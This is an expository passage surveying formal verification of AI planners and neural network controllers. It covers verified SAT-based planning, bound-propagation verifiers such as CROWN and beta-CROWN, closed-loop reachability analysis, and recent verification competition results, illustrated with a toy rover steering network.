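A validator cannot check a planner's report that no plan exists, because there is no plan to replay. This matters for safety when an engineer asks for a plan that leads to a dangerous state, hoping that none exists. If the report is wrong, the engineer may conclude that the state is unreachable when it is not.

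In *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* (2020), Abdulaziz and Kurz verified the core of a SAT-based planner. Such a planner uses the idea behind bounded model checking. It writes a formula whose solutions describe plans up to a chosen length, then translates the SAT solver's solution back into a plan. Abdulaziz and Kurz proved in Isabelle/HOL that the formula has a solution whenever a short enough plan exists, and that every plan translated back from a solution is valid.

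The program has about 1,200 lines and its proof about 17,500. The program is about ten times slower than Madagascar, an established planner of the same type, and often runs out of memory. In the logistics problems, for instance, the SAT solver found solutions to 358 formulas from the verified program and 986 from Madagascar. The comparison also revealed a bug in Madagascar, which in at least 24 cases produced a formula with no solution even though a plan within the chosen length existed.

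The proof does not cover the SAT solver or the program for grounding the action schemas used in the experiments, neither of which was verified. Verified SAT solvers exist, as do verified methods for computing the maximum plan length a planner needs to search. If the planner finds no plan up to that length, it can conclude that none exists.

A planner can return a certificate, which is evidence that no plan exists, for a separate program to check. In the worst case, these certificates are exponentially long unless the complexity classes NP and PSPACE are equal, which most experts doubt. Wang and Abdulaziz use certificates in their system for planning problems whose actions have durations. A verified program translates the problem into timed automata, a fast but unverified model checker searches them, and a verified checker examines the resulting certificate. A bug in the model checker can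 prevent the system from giving an answer, but it cannot make the system wrongly report that no plan exists.

### If the domain model is wrong

Suppose the climb from base to the ridge takes two units of charge in reality but only one in the model. A validator would approve the four-drive plan above, and a verified planner could return it, because both use the model as the definition of what actions do. Every theorem about the validator and the planner would still be true, but the real rover would reach the site with one unit, use it to return to the ridge and be stranded there.

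Model checking can expose errors of this kind when they make the model conflict with a separate requirement. For example, the small drilling model allowed a rover to transmit data before drilling. A validator would have accepted a plan that did this, because the plan followed the model. But a wrong figure for battery use may not conflict with any requirement, and then only a comparison with the real rover can reveal it.

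### How much of a deployed planner gets verified?

Full verification of a deployed planner is rare, if it has been done at all. It would have to cover the domain model, the planning program and the executive. None of the missions described here verified all three, and their engineers relied mainly on testing. According to Cesta and colleagues, Remote Agent's testers had its planner generate hundreds of plans from different initial states and goals, and a program checked each plan against a list of requirements. JPL tested Earth Observer 1's planning software in a similar way.

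Remote Agent's formal qualification for flight used conventional tests, not model checking. Over 18 months, tests on simple simulators exposed 100 to 200 bugs. As a further safeguard, a single command from the ground or from the spacecraft's own fault protection could switch Remote Agent off.

Pecheur considered complete systems of this kind to be out of reach for model checking, because a model of the planning program and all its data would be laborious to write and would have an enormous number of states. Checking the parts separately is not enough either. A planner that searches with rules of thumb can miss a valid plan even when its model is correct, and a sound diagnosis program can miss a fault because it lacks the necessary sensor data. Pecheur's alternative was to run the real program with a simulated spacecraft and explore many scenarios systematically, stopping at each choice to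 try the different branches. This is slower than model checking and can cover only a limited set of scenarios.

Researchers have since released verified planning software. FormPlan's *PDDL Plan Validator* page, for example, lists verified validators and a verified SAT-based planner. The published evaluations of these tools, including the 2025 work by Wang and Abdulaziz, use benchmark problems rather than the planners of working spacecraft or robots.

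## How is a property of a single neural network proved?

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula with fixed weights. It has no actions or transitions for a model checker to explore, and its inputs are real numbers, so a search cannot try them all. To prove a property of the network alone, in the open loop, a verifier has to bound the formula's value over a whole region of inputs at once.

### The network and the property

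A feed-forward network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector b. All layers except the last then apply an activation function to every entry of the result. Much verification research concerns the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Each such entry, together with its activation function, is a neuron. A network with two hidden layers of neurons computes

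f(x) = W₃ ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

An input-output property consists of a box, which gives a range for each input, and a set of allowed outputs. The network has the property if every input in the box leads to an allowed output. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) puts all such properties into one standard form. It appends layers that turn the network's output into a single number, which is positive exactly when the output is allowed. The verifier looks for the minimum of this number over the box. If the minimum is positive, the property holds. If it is negative, the input that produces it is a counterexample.

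As an example, take a toy steering network for the rover. Its only input is the offset x, measured in meters to the left of the center line and limited to the range from −1 to 1. It returns the turn rate

u(x) = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x)

A positive turn rate means a left turn, so ReLU(−x) is the left-turn neuron and ReLU(x) the right-turn neuron. A little thought shows that u(x) = −x, but a verifier has to work this out from the weights. Suppose the engineer wants to prove two properties:

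- Range: the turn rate stays strictly between −1.2 and 1.2. In standard form, the minimum of 1.2 − u and 1.2 + u must be positive.
- Agreement: the turn rate differs by less than 0.6 from −x, the output of a simple hand-written rule. This means that u(x) + x stays strictly between −0.6 and 0.6.

### Two cases for every ReLU

A ReLU is either active, when its input is positive and it returns that input unchanged, or inactive, when its input is negative and it returns zero. Once every neuron is fixed as active or inactive, the whole network is linear, and a linear programming solver can find the minimum quickly.

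The proof is difficult because there can be so many combinations of active and inactive neurons. The toy network has four. Only the left-turn neuron is active when x is negative, and only the right-turn neuron is active when x is positive. The other two combinations occur only at x = 0. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2^300 combinations, about 2 × 10^90. Since the verification problem is NP-complete, no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

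A mixed-integer solver handles linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give such a solver one yes-or-no variable d for each ReLU. If the neuron's input z lies between a low value l < 0 and a high value h > 0, its output y has to satisfy

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ h·d, y ≤ z − l·(1 − d), d = 0 or 1

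These constraints force y = z when d = 1 and y = 0 when d = 0, so the encoding is exact.

Neurons whose input cannot change sign within the box are stable and need no such variable. Tjeng and colleagues therefore compute rough values of l and h quickly before they start the solver, then apply a slower, tighter method only to neurons whose input could still have either sign. On one classifier of handwritten digits, their verifier took an average of 3.5 seconds per image when they computed l and h only for images close to the one in question, and 58 seconds when they computed them for all possible images.

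An SMT solver decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. A simple encoding of a network would make the solver go through the combinations of active and inactive neurons. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) postpones these case distinctions for as long as possible. It extends the simplex method, the classic procedure for linear programs, by representing each ReLU with two variables, one for its input and one for its output. The values of these variables may temporarily violate the ReLU function, and the algorithm repairs violated constraints one at a time.

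Suppose the question is whether the toy network's turn rate can reach 0.5. All variables start at 0, and the search could go as follows:

1. The turn rate is too low, so the algorithm sets it to 0.5.
2. The turn rate must equal the left-turn neuron's output minus the right-turn neuron's, so the left-turn neuron's output becomes 0.5.
3. That neuron's input is still 0, which breaks the ReLU rule, so the input becomes 0.5.
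4. This input equals −x, so x becomes −0.5. The right-turn neuron's input becomes −0.5 too, which fits its output of 0.

All constraints now hold, and x = −0.5 is the answer. The algorithm never had to split a ReLU into two cases. In their experiments, Katz and colleagues allowed a split only after the algorithm had repaired the same ReLU five times.

A split also narrows the possible ranges of other variables, which can make more neurons stable. On networks for aircraft collision avoidance, splitting about 10% of the ReLUs often settled all the others. The algorithm also traces each contradiction to the split that caused it. If a contradiction appears after eight nested splits but the fifth caused it, the algorithm can undo the last three at once.

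### Interval propagation

The cheapest way to bound a network is to pass a range for each number through the layers. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each range by its midpoint μ and half-width r. A layer with weights W and vector b turns these into

new midpoint = Wμ + b, new half-width = |W| r

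where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends of a range gives the new range. The whole computation costs about as much as running the network twice.

In the toy network, −x and x both range from −1 to 1. After the ReLUs, both neurons range from 0 to 1, so their difference lies between −1 and 1, which proves the range property. For the agreement property, the verifier has to add x to this difference, and it gets a range of −2 to 2. The proof fails because the intervals do not capture that u falls when x rises.

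Interval propagation also doesn't account for dependences between neurons. Bunel and colleagues use a small network with the output −ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), where both inputs range from −2 to 2, and want to prove that the output stays above −5. At least one of the two ReLUs is always zero, so the true minimum is −4. Interval propagation assumes both can reach 4 at the same time and gives a lower bound of −8.

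### Linear bounds

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced CROWN, a method that bounds each neuron by straight lines instead of constants. If the input z of a ReLU lies between l < 0 and h > 0, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ h/(h − l) · (z − l), for any α from 0 to 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α is free.

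CROWN works backward from the output, which is a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer. To get an upper bound, it replaces each neuron with a positive weight by its upper line and each neuron with a negative weight by its lower line. It then writes the inputs of these neurons in terms of the previous layer and repeats the replacement until only the network's inputs remain. The result is a linear function, which has its maximum over a box at one of the corners. To obtain l and h for a hidden neuron, CROWN treats that neuron as an output and runs the same procedure on the layers before it. In 2018, the method could bound a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

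For both neurons of the toy network, l = −1 and h = 1, so the upper line is 0.5z + 0.5. With α = 0.5, the bounds are

−0.5x ≤ ReLU(−x) ≤ −0.5x + 0.5
0.5x ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.5

Subtracting the right-turn neuron from the left-turn neuron gives

−x − 0.5 ≤ u(x) ≤ −x + 0.5

As plain numbers, these bounds are looser than the intervals. They allow turn rates from −1.5 to 1.5, so they do not prove the range property. But they keep the dependence on x, so when the verifier adds x, the x terms cancel and leave −0.5 to 0.5, which proves the agreement property. A similar cancellation in the network of Bunel and colleagues gives the exact minimum of −4.

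The best slope depends on the property, as the toy network shows:

| Method | Bounds on u(x) | Range of u(x) | Range of u(x) + x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −1 and 1 | −1 to 1 | −2 to 2 |
| Linear, α = 0.5 | −x − 0.5 and −x + 0.5 | −1.5 to 1.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Linear, α = 0 | −0.5x − 0.5 and −0.5x + 0.5 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |

Zhang and colleagues set α to 1 if h is at least −l, and to 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU. Later versions adjust the slopes by gradient ascent to get the tightest bound for the property being verified. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Beta-CROWN* that every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the adjustment can stop at any time without making the verifier unsound.

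In the toy network, u(x) + x is always zero, but no choice of slopes brings the bound on it below 0.5. To prove agreement to within 0.4, the verifier would have to split the problem.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound first computes bounds for the whole problem. If they are too loose to settle it, the method splits the problem into cases and repeats the process on each one until the bounds settle every case. Bunel and colleagues show that Reluplex and several other early verifiers are special cases of this scheme.

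Some verifiers split the input box. Cutting the toy network's box at x = 0 makes both neurons stable in each half. The linear bounds then coincide, and the verifier obtains u(x) = −x exactly. For networks with several inputs, Li and colleagues recommend multiplying the width of each input's range by the absolute value of its coefficient in the current linear bound, then splitting the input with the largest product. If the bound is 3y + 0.5θ, where the offset y has a range of width 1 and the heading error θ has a range of width 2, the products are 3 and 1, so the verifier splits the offset.

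Random sampling can reduce the work of bounding a network's possible outputs. Everett describes a method that first runs the network on random inputs and records the range of their outputs. It stops splitting any input box whose computed output bounds lie within that range, because tightening them could not shrink the final bound.

Splitting inputs works well for controllers with only a few inputs, but an image network has thousands. Verifiers of image networks usually split neurons instead, with z ≥ 0 in one case and z < 0 in the other. They estimate how much each split would improve the bound and choose a promising one.

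**Split constraints in β-CROWN.** Splitting a neuron adds a condition, such as z ≥ 0, on a value inside the network. This condition is difficult for CROWN to handle because it generally does not correspond to a smaller box of inputs. Earlier verifiers passed such conditions to a linear programming solver, which is accurate but slow. Wang and colleagues' β-CROWN adds them to the linear bound itself.

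Suppose the verifier splits the toy network's left-turn neuron and examines the case in which it is active, so −x ≥ 0. In so small a network this condition simply halves the box, but assume that the verifier keeps the full box, as it would for a neuron deep inside a large network. The left-turn neuron now contributes exactly −x, and the right-turn neuron is at most 0.5x + 0.5, so

u(x) ≥ −1.5x − 0.5

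Over the full box, the right-hand side is lowest at x = 1, where it equals −2. But x = 1 violates the condition. β-CROWN therefore adds a term with a multiplier β ≥ 0:

u(x) ≥ −1.5x − 0.5 + βx

For every x that satisfies the condition, βx is zero or negative, so the new bound is still valid. With β = 1.5, the terms in x cancel and the bound rises from −2 to −0.5. The true minimum in this case is 0, which the verifier reaches after it also splits the right-turn neuron.

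In a large network, each split neuron has its own multiplier, and the verifier adjusts the multipliers and slopes together by gradient ascent. Wang and colleagues proved that the best slopes and multipliers give the same result as the linear program, provided that both methods use the same l and h for each neuron. If a combination of splits is impossible, the bound can grow without limit, so the verifier can detect that combination and drop it. With branch and bound, the method is sound and complete for ReLU networks.

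Wang and colleagues compared β-CROWN with other verifiers on 100 properties of a small image classifier, with a limit of one hour per property. An older verifier based on linear programming examined about 1,000 cases per property on average, while β-CROWN examined about 208,000. β-CROWN was still 20 times as fast, and it ran out of time on 3% of the properties, compared with 36% for the older verifier. This is partly because β-CROWN can bound many cases at once on a graphics processor (GPU), while the linear programs run on ordinary processors.

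A verifier usually looks for a counterexample first. α,β-CROWN, the tool that Li and colleagues describe, starts from many inputs and changes them step by step to bring the network closer to a violation. If it finds no counterexample, it computes linear bounds once for the whole box, and only then begins to split. This first search can miss a counterexample. Using ten random starts and 200 steps, Gowal and colleagues failed to make a network misread a handwritten eight, but an exhaustive search then found a change of the same size that made the network read it as a two.

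### Zonotopes and star sets

Other verifiers pass geometric shapes through the network. *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (Tran and Xiang, 2020) surveys these methods. Some compute the exact set of outputs as a collection of polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides, but the number of polytopes can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

A zonotope is a simpler shape, given by a center c and a list of directions g₁ to gₖ:

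{ c + e₁g₁ + … + eₖgₖ : each eᵢ is between −1 and 1 }

A layer's weights turn one zonotope into another exactly. An unstable ReLU does not, so the verifier encloses its output in a slightly larger zonotope with an additional term. In the toy network, x is simply e₁. A common enclosure gives −0.5e₁ + 0.25 + 0.25e₂ for the left-turn neuron and 0.5e₁ + 0.25 + 0.25e₃ for the right-turn neuron. Their difference is

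−e₁ + 0.25e₂ − 0.25e₃

which lies within 0.5 of −x. These are the bounds that CROWN finds with both slopes at 0.5, and here the shared term e₁ carries the dependence on x.

A star set has the same form, but its coefficients can satisfy any list of linear constraints instead of each ranging from −1 to 1. A verifier can therefore cut a star into two stars where a neuron's input is zero, whereas cutting a zonotope this way usually produces pieces that aren't zonotopes. Cutting at every unstable neuron gives the exact set of outputs but can produce exponentially many stars. The tool NNV first tries looser enclosures and computes the exact set only if they fail and exact analysis is possible for the network. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), NNV's exact analysis can also return the complete set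 of inputs that violate a property, while most methods return only one.

### Smooth activations

Many controllers use smooth activation functions such as tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. The exact encodings for ReLU do not work for these functions, which cannot be divided into a finite number of linear pieces. CROWN needs only one line above the curve and one below it. For positive z, tanh bends downward, so a chord between the ends of the range lies below it and any tangent lies above it. Between 0 and 2, for example, tanh(z) is at least 0.48z and at most about 0.42z + 0.34. If the range includes both positive and negative numbers, Zhang and colleagues draw each line through one end of the curve and tangent to it on the other side of zero.

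Splitting a ReLU at zero leaves two straight pieces, but the pieces of a split tanh are still curved, so splitting narrows the gap between the lines that bound it without ever closing it. A verifier can eventually prove a property that holds with some margin, but it may keep splitting forever if there is no margin.

Where to split also matters, because zero is no longer the natural choice. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) calculates in advance, for many possible ranges, which split leaves the smallest area between the upper and lower lines. The verifier then looks up the split in a table. On a network with sine activations, this method raised the share of test problems verified from 4% to 60%.

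### Training networks that are easier to verify

Two networks can compute the same function and still differ in how hard they are to verify. Between −1 and 1, the network 1 − ReLU(x + 1) also returns −x. Its only neuron is active throughout this range, so linear bounds are exact without any split.

Training can favor such networks. Gowal and colleagues train classifiers to minimize

κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (worst-case loss according to interval bounds)

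Training starts with κ at 1 and an input box of zero width, then gradually reduces κ to one half and widens the box. The networks adapt until the interval bounds, which are loose for ordinary networks, become fairly tight.

They tested this on handwritten digits, allowing every pixel to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. For 8% of the images, the network misread the digit or the verifier found no proof, compared with 19% for the best earlier method. For small color images and much smaller changes, the share fell only from 78% to 68%. This kind of training must balance ease of proof against accuracy on ordinary inputs. Li and colleagues recommend a similar approach for controllers, since linear bounds are also differentiable and can be part of the training loss.

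### Why bound propagation leads

Combining linear bounds with branch and bound is now the most successful approach. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN won the 2025 edition of the field's annual competition. NeuralSAT, which came second, combines bounds with the conflict analysis used in SAT solvers. PyRAT and CORA, which use zonotopes, came next, followed by NNV and nnenum, which use star sets.

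Verifiers use linear bounds mainly because they are fast to compute. Bounding a case takes about as much work as computing the gradient for one training step, and according to Li and colleagues, a GPU can process tens of thousands of cases at the same time. Mixed-integer and SMT solvers do more work on each case and cannot use GPUs nearly as well. Linear bounds also let a verifier handle any operation that it can enclose between two linear functions, including sines and products.

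Some tools also combine techniques from different approaches. α,β-CROWN passes some small networks to a mixed-integer solver, nnenum has added bounds similar to CROWN's, and CORA splits both inputs and neurons. The ranking partly depends on how many kinds of problem each tool accepts, since α,β-CROWN and PyRAT entered every benchmark in 2025 and CORA entered only nine.

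## How is a network verified together with the system it controls?

To predict how the controlled system will behave, a verifier has to combine bounds on the network's output with the system's equations of motion. The standard method is closed-loop reachability analysis, which starts with a set of initial states and computes, for each step up to a fixed horizon, a set that contains every state the system could be in.

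### Following a set of states through time

Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, define the reachable sets by repeated use of the closed loop g:

R(0) = the set of initial states, R(t+1) = g(R(t))

The verifier computes an over-approximation of each set as follows:

1. It bounds the network's output over the current set of states.
2. It pushes the set through the equations of motion, using those bounds, and encloses the result in a simple shape such as a box.
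3. It checks whether the new set overlaps the forbidden states.
4. It repeats the process with the new set until it reaches the horizon.

If no set overlaps the forbidden states, the system is proven safe for every initial state, but only up to the horizon. An overlap may be a false alarm, so the verifier tightens its sets or looks for a counterexample.

As an example, take the toy steering network from the previous section, which has two neurons and returns u(x) = −x. Give it a very simple plant, in which the network's command shifts the rover sideways:

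x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.5 u(x(t))

The true loop halves the offset at every step, so a rover that starts within a meter of the center line is within a millimeter of it after ten steps.

### Why the enclosure grows

Suppose the verifier uses intervals. For x between −1 and 1, it correctly computes that u also lies between −1 and 1. It then adds half of this range to the range of x and gets a range of −1.5 to 1.5 for the next offset. The 1.5 comes from combining x = 1 with u = 1, although the network returns −1 at x = 1. The next step starts from the wider range and repeats the error. After ten steps, the verifier can guarantee only that the rover is within 58 meters of the line.

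Everett and colleagues criticize earlier methods for this reason, because they first bounded the control and then applied its extreme values to every state. Linear bounds keep the connection between state and action. If x lies between −r and r and both lower lines have a slope of 0.5, CROWN gives

−x − 0.5r ≤ u(x) ≤ −x + 0.5r

Substituting this into the plant gives

0.5x(t) − 0.25r ≤ x(t+1) ≤ 0.5x(t) + 0.25r

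so the next offset is at most 0.75r. The enclosure is still too large, but now it shrinks.

| Method | Radius multiplied each step by | Radius after ten steps, starting from 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1.5 | 58 m |
| Linear bounds, slopes of 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.056 m |
| True system | 0.5 | 0.001 m |

The choice of slope also matters here. With slopes of 0, the radius would stay at 1, while slopes of 1 happen to give the true factor of 0.5. Splitting the initial range at x = 0 also gives the true factor. Li and colleagues treat the network and the plant as a single computation graph, so their tool can cancel the terms in x without special handling.

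Enclosures also grow through wrapping, which happens when a simple shape fits the true set badly. Suppose the state has two variables and each step rotates it by 45 degrees around the origin. A square of initial states becomes a diamond, and the smallest upright square around the diamond is 1.41 times as wide as the original. After eight steps, the true set is back where it began, but the verifier's square is 16 times as wide as the true set. Turning vehicles cause similar growth. Zonotopes can be rotated without loss, so wrapping affects them less.

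A verifier that computes a new box at every step also discards information about how the current state depends on the initial one. Bounding several steps together in terms of the initial state usually gives tighter bounds but takes more computation, so *Closing the Loop* first computes a box for each step and bounds several steps together only where the boxes are too loose.

Another remedy is to divide the initial set and analyze each part separately. Everett and colleagues combined this with linear bounds and cut the excess size of the enclosures to a fifth of an earlier method's, in 1/150 of the time. Their method is designed mainly for linear plants, and they also applied it to a system with 270 state variables.

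### Motion between control steps

A real rover keeps moving between the network's commands. The network might read the state every tenth of a second and hold its command until the next reading. If the verifier checked only the states at those readings, it could miss a collision between them, so it has to enclose the rover's whole path.

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers* (2026) describes a common way to verify a network together with the system it controls. At each reading, the method uses CROWN to bound the network's command. It then treats the command as an extra state variable that stays constant until the next reading, and encloses the plant's motion over that interval.

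### Ways to represent the set

Many tools use Taylor models to enclose the plant's motion. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (Le, McCandless and colleagues, 2026) defines a Taylor model as a polynomial and an interval, called the remainder, that bounds the polynomial's error. For example, if the rover's heading error θ is between −0.5 and 0.5, θ − θ³/6 approximates sin θ with an error of at most 0.0003. The polynomial's variables usually represent the initial state, so the model shows how the current state depends on the initial one.

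The remainders are intervals and grow like intervals. When a verifier multiplies two Taylor models with polynomials p₁ and p₂ and remainders I₁ and I₂, the new remainder is

range(p₁) · I₂ + range(p₂) · I₁ + I₁ · I₂

Once the remainders are large, the method is little better than interval propagation. Many tools then use shrink wrapping, which replaces the polynomials and their remainders with a set that has no remainder. The new set is slightly larger at that step, but the verifier can again track it with polynomials.

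Le and colleagues applied these techniques to controllers that plan a few steps ahead by gradient descent each time they act, rather than to networks. The verifier has to compute every gradient step as well as the physical motion. Computing five seconds of flight for a two-dimensional quadcopter took 71 minutes, and five seconds for a cart balancing a pole took more than five hours. The initial positions in both tests varied by no more than a tenth of a millimeter.

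CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, uses polynomial zonotopes. These extend ordinary zonotopes by allowing powers and products of the coefficients, so they can describe curved sets. For example, the points (e, e²) for e between −1 and 1 form a piece of a parabola, which no ordinary zonotope can represent exactly.

CORA passes the same kind of set through the network and the plant, which preserves much of the dependence between state and action. But according to *Closing the Loop*, such tools must analyze the network with methods designed for plants and cannot fully use fast network verifiers.

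**Separate bounds.** Other tools use one method for the network and another for the plant. CROWN-Reach, from the team behind α,β-CROWN, bounds the network with linear functions on a GPU and combines them with Taylor models of the plant. JuliaReach also uses Taylor models for the plant but zonotopes for the network. immrax, from the Georgia Institute of Technology, turns the original system into a larger one whose variables describe the bounds. For the toy rover, it could track the lowest and highest possible offsets as two variables, so a single run of the larger system encloses all runs of the original. These tools can handle larger networks, but they have to translate between two descriptions at every control step, which can lose precision.

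OVERTVerify and OvertPoly encode the whole problem as a mixed-integer program. They enclose each curved function in the equations of motion between two surfaces made of flat pieces, and represent the ReLUs with yes-or-no variables. To analyze ten steps together, they link ten copies of the network and plant, and a solver finds the lowest and highest value of each state variable after the tenth step.

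This retains the dependences that boxes discard, but each copy adds yes-or-no variables. The encoding also requires ReLU networks. In the tests reported in *Closing the Loop*, verifying a simple car model took OvertPoly 3,941 seconds, OVERTVerify 16,348 seconds and CORA 13 seconds.

### Working backward

A verifier can also start with the goal or the forbidden states and compute which earlier states lead there. With disturbances, some earlier states are certain to lead there and others only might. Suppose wheel slip can move the toy rover by up to 0.1 meters in either direction at each step, and the target is to be within 0.5 meters of the line. The rover is certain to be in the target one step later if its offset is at most 0.8 meters, and it might be if its offset is up to 1.2 meters.

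Akinwande and colleagues call these the must-reachable and may-reachable sets. A proof that the system reaches its goal needs a set that lies inside the must-reachable set, because any extra state might miss the goal. A proof that it avoids a crater needs a set that contains the may-reachable set, because any omitted state might lead to the crater.

A network cannot simply be run in reverse, because many inputs can give the same output. Akinwande and colleagues instead enclose the may-reachable set in a box. They use a mixed-integer solver to find the sides of the box, which are the lowest and highest values of each state variable among states that can reach the target in one step. Bounds on the dynamics are tighter inside this box, so repeating the calculation there can shrink it further. On a six-variable model of a rotating aircraft, repetition made the final box about 200 times smaller.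 Their most successful method for finding part of the must-reachable set samples states from the box, fits a smaller box among the samples that land in the target, and confirms the result by forward analysis.

The FABRIC strategy divides the horizon between forward and backward analysis. For the car model, it computes 47 steps forward from the initial states and three steps backward from the goal. If the last forward set lies inside the must-reachable set from the backward analysis, the car reaches the goal.

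This saves time on some problems but not others. With the smallest of three networks for the car, forward analysis alone took 1,303 seconds, while FABRIC took 281 seconds for the goal and 292 for the forbidden states. For an easier system, a cart on a spring, forward analysis took two seconds and FABRIC took 17 in total. For the rotating aircraft, FABRIC was faster than forward analysis on the forbidden states but took almost twice as long for both proofs together.

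### The 2026 ARCH competition

Developers of closed-loop verifiers compare their tools every year at ARCH, a workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems. The organizers call it a friendly competition and do not rank the tools. In 2026, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach took part, working on 12 benchmarks with up to 12 state variables (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). The networks had at most five hidden layers and a thousand neurons, which is smaller than some networks that verifiers can analyze in the open loop. The longest time horizon was 40 seconds.

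The table gives times in seconds for selected benchmarks. "Unknown" means that the tool found neither a proof nor a violation.

| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control: keep a safe distance when the car ahead brakes | 6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Car model: reach a small target area | 4 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller: stay within limits | 4 | Unknown | 67 | 825 |
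| Quadrotor: climb to a given height | 12 | 33 | 3,466 | Unknown |
| Airplane: stay within limits | 12 | Violated (6.8) | Violated (6.1) | Violated (1.9) |
| Spacecraft docking: obey a speed limit | 4 | Unknown | No result | Unknown |

immrax is missing from the table because it assumes that the network updates its command continuously instead of at fixed intervals, which changes the verdict on one pendulum controller.

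No tool was best on every problem. CORA verified the quadrotor about 100 times as fast as CROWN-Reach, which had to divide the set of initial states into 1,024 parts. JuliaReach could verify it only after shrinking the range of each initial position and velocity to a hundredth of its width. On the double pendulum, CORA failed, but CROWN-Reach succeeded with 225 parts and JuliaReach with 72.

Before attempting a proof, CORA simulates random runs to look for a violation. Because simulations involve numerical error, CORA confirms a violation by enclosing the run in a reachable set before reporting it. For the airplane, JuliaReach started from the highest permitted value of each variable and found a violation within 0.7 seconds of simulated flight.

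Spacecraft docking remained unsolved, even though it has only four state variables and simulations suggest that the controller is safe. The spacecraft must keep its speed below a limit that falls as it approaches its target:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 · distance

Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear requirement. The initial states also leave very little margin. At the nearest permitted starting point, the distance is 99 meters, so the limit is 0.403 meters per second, and the highest permitted initial speed is 0.396. Overestimating the speed there by 2% is enough to make the computed states overlap with the forbidden states. JuliaReach did find a proof after halving the range of initial velocities.

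Frequent control steps also make verification harder. In the cart-pole benchmark, a network corrects a cart every 0.02 seconds to balance a pole, so a ten-second run alternates between network and plant 500 times. No tool verified this benchmark for all the specified initial states. CORA verified it with each initial range narrowed to 40% of its width.

The field advanced little between 2025 and 2026. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) used the same 12 benchmarks with five tools, the four from 2026 and NNV. Those four tools proved or refuted essentially the same properties in both years. The main change was in speed, with JuliaReach's time on the double pendulum falling from 40 minutes to 14.

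### The effect of robust training

The choice of training method can make a closed loop much easier to verify. In the navigation benchmark, a robot has six seconds to drive around an obstacle and reach its goal. The organizers supplied two networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. They trained one with ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights using individual states. For the other, they represented uncertainty about the state as a set and adjusted the weights using the whole set.

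| Tool | Ordinary controller | Controller trained for robustness |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s | 22 s |
| JuliaReach | Not verified | 7.6 s |

CORA verified the ordinary controller only by repeatedly splitting the set of initial states. CROWN-Reach split the set into 640 parts for the ordinary controller and 25 for the robust one. The robust controller's advantage therefore does not depend on one verification method, although the comparison covers only one task and one network of each kind. Like the classifiers that Gowal and colleagues trained with interval bounds, the robust controller was easier to verify without being smaller.

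### Splitting the plant and the network together

Branch and bound made network verifiers much stronger, and *Closing the Loop* extends it to the whole closed loop. Its tool, CLIPPER, represents all time steps as one graph in which each step contains a copy of the network and the plant. It bounds the plant's nonlinear parts above and below with linear functions, as CROWN does with neurons, and can then pass bounds through the entire graph.

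If the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER splits the problem into cases. It can split a neuron or the range of a state variable at any time step. For example, it could separate the runs in which the rover points left at step 15 from those in which it points right. It then computes new enclosures of the plant for each case. To choose a split, it calculates how strongly the final bound depends on each candidate and takes the one with the largest effect.

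The evaluation used discrete-time versions of nine ARCH systems, which gave 12 test instances. The specification holds in eight, so a tool could certify it. In the other four, sampled runs indicate that it fails in discrete time, so the only test was whether a tool could compute the reachable sets.

| Tool | Certified, out of 8 | Only sets computed, out of 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPPER | 6 | 4 | 10 |
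| CORA | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| immrax | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| CROWN-Reach | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| OvertPoly | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| OVERTVerify | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Every tool, including CLIPPER, failed on the quadrotor and spacecraft docking. CLIPPER proved one more instance than CORA, the rotating aircraft. CORA was faster on the car model and both navigation controllers, probably because CLIPPER reports its reachable sets as axis-aligned boxes, which add overestimation when a vehicle turns (the wrapping effect). On cruise control, CLIPPER took half a second and CORA took a minute.

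These results do not carry over to continuous time. In the ARCH competition, CORA verified both the quadrotor and the rotating aircraft in continuous time, though it could verify neither in discrete time. CROWN-Reach has no discrete-time mode, so CLIPPER's developers had to modify it for the comparison.

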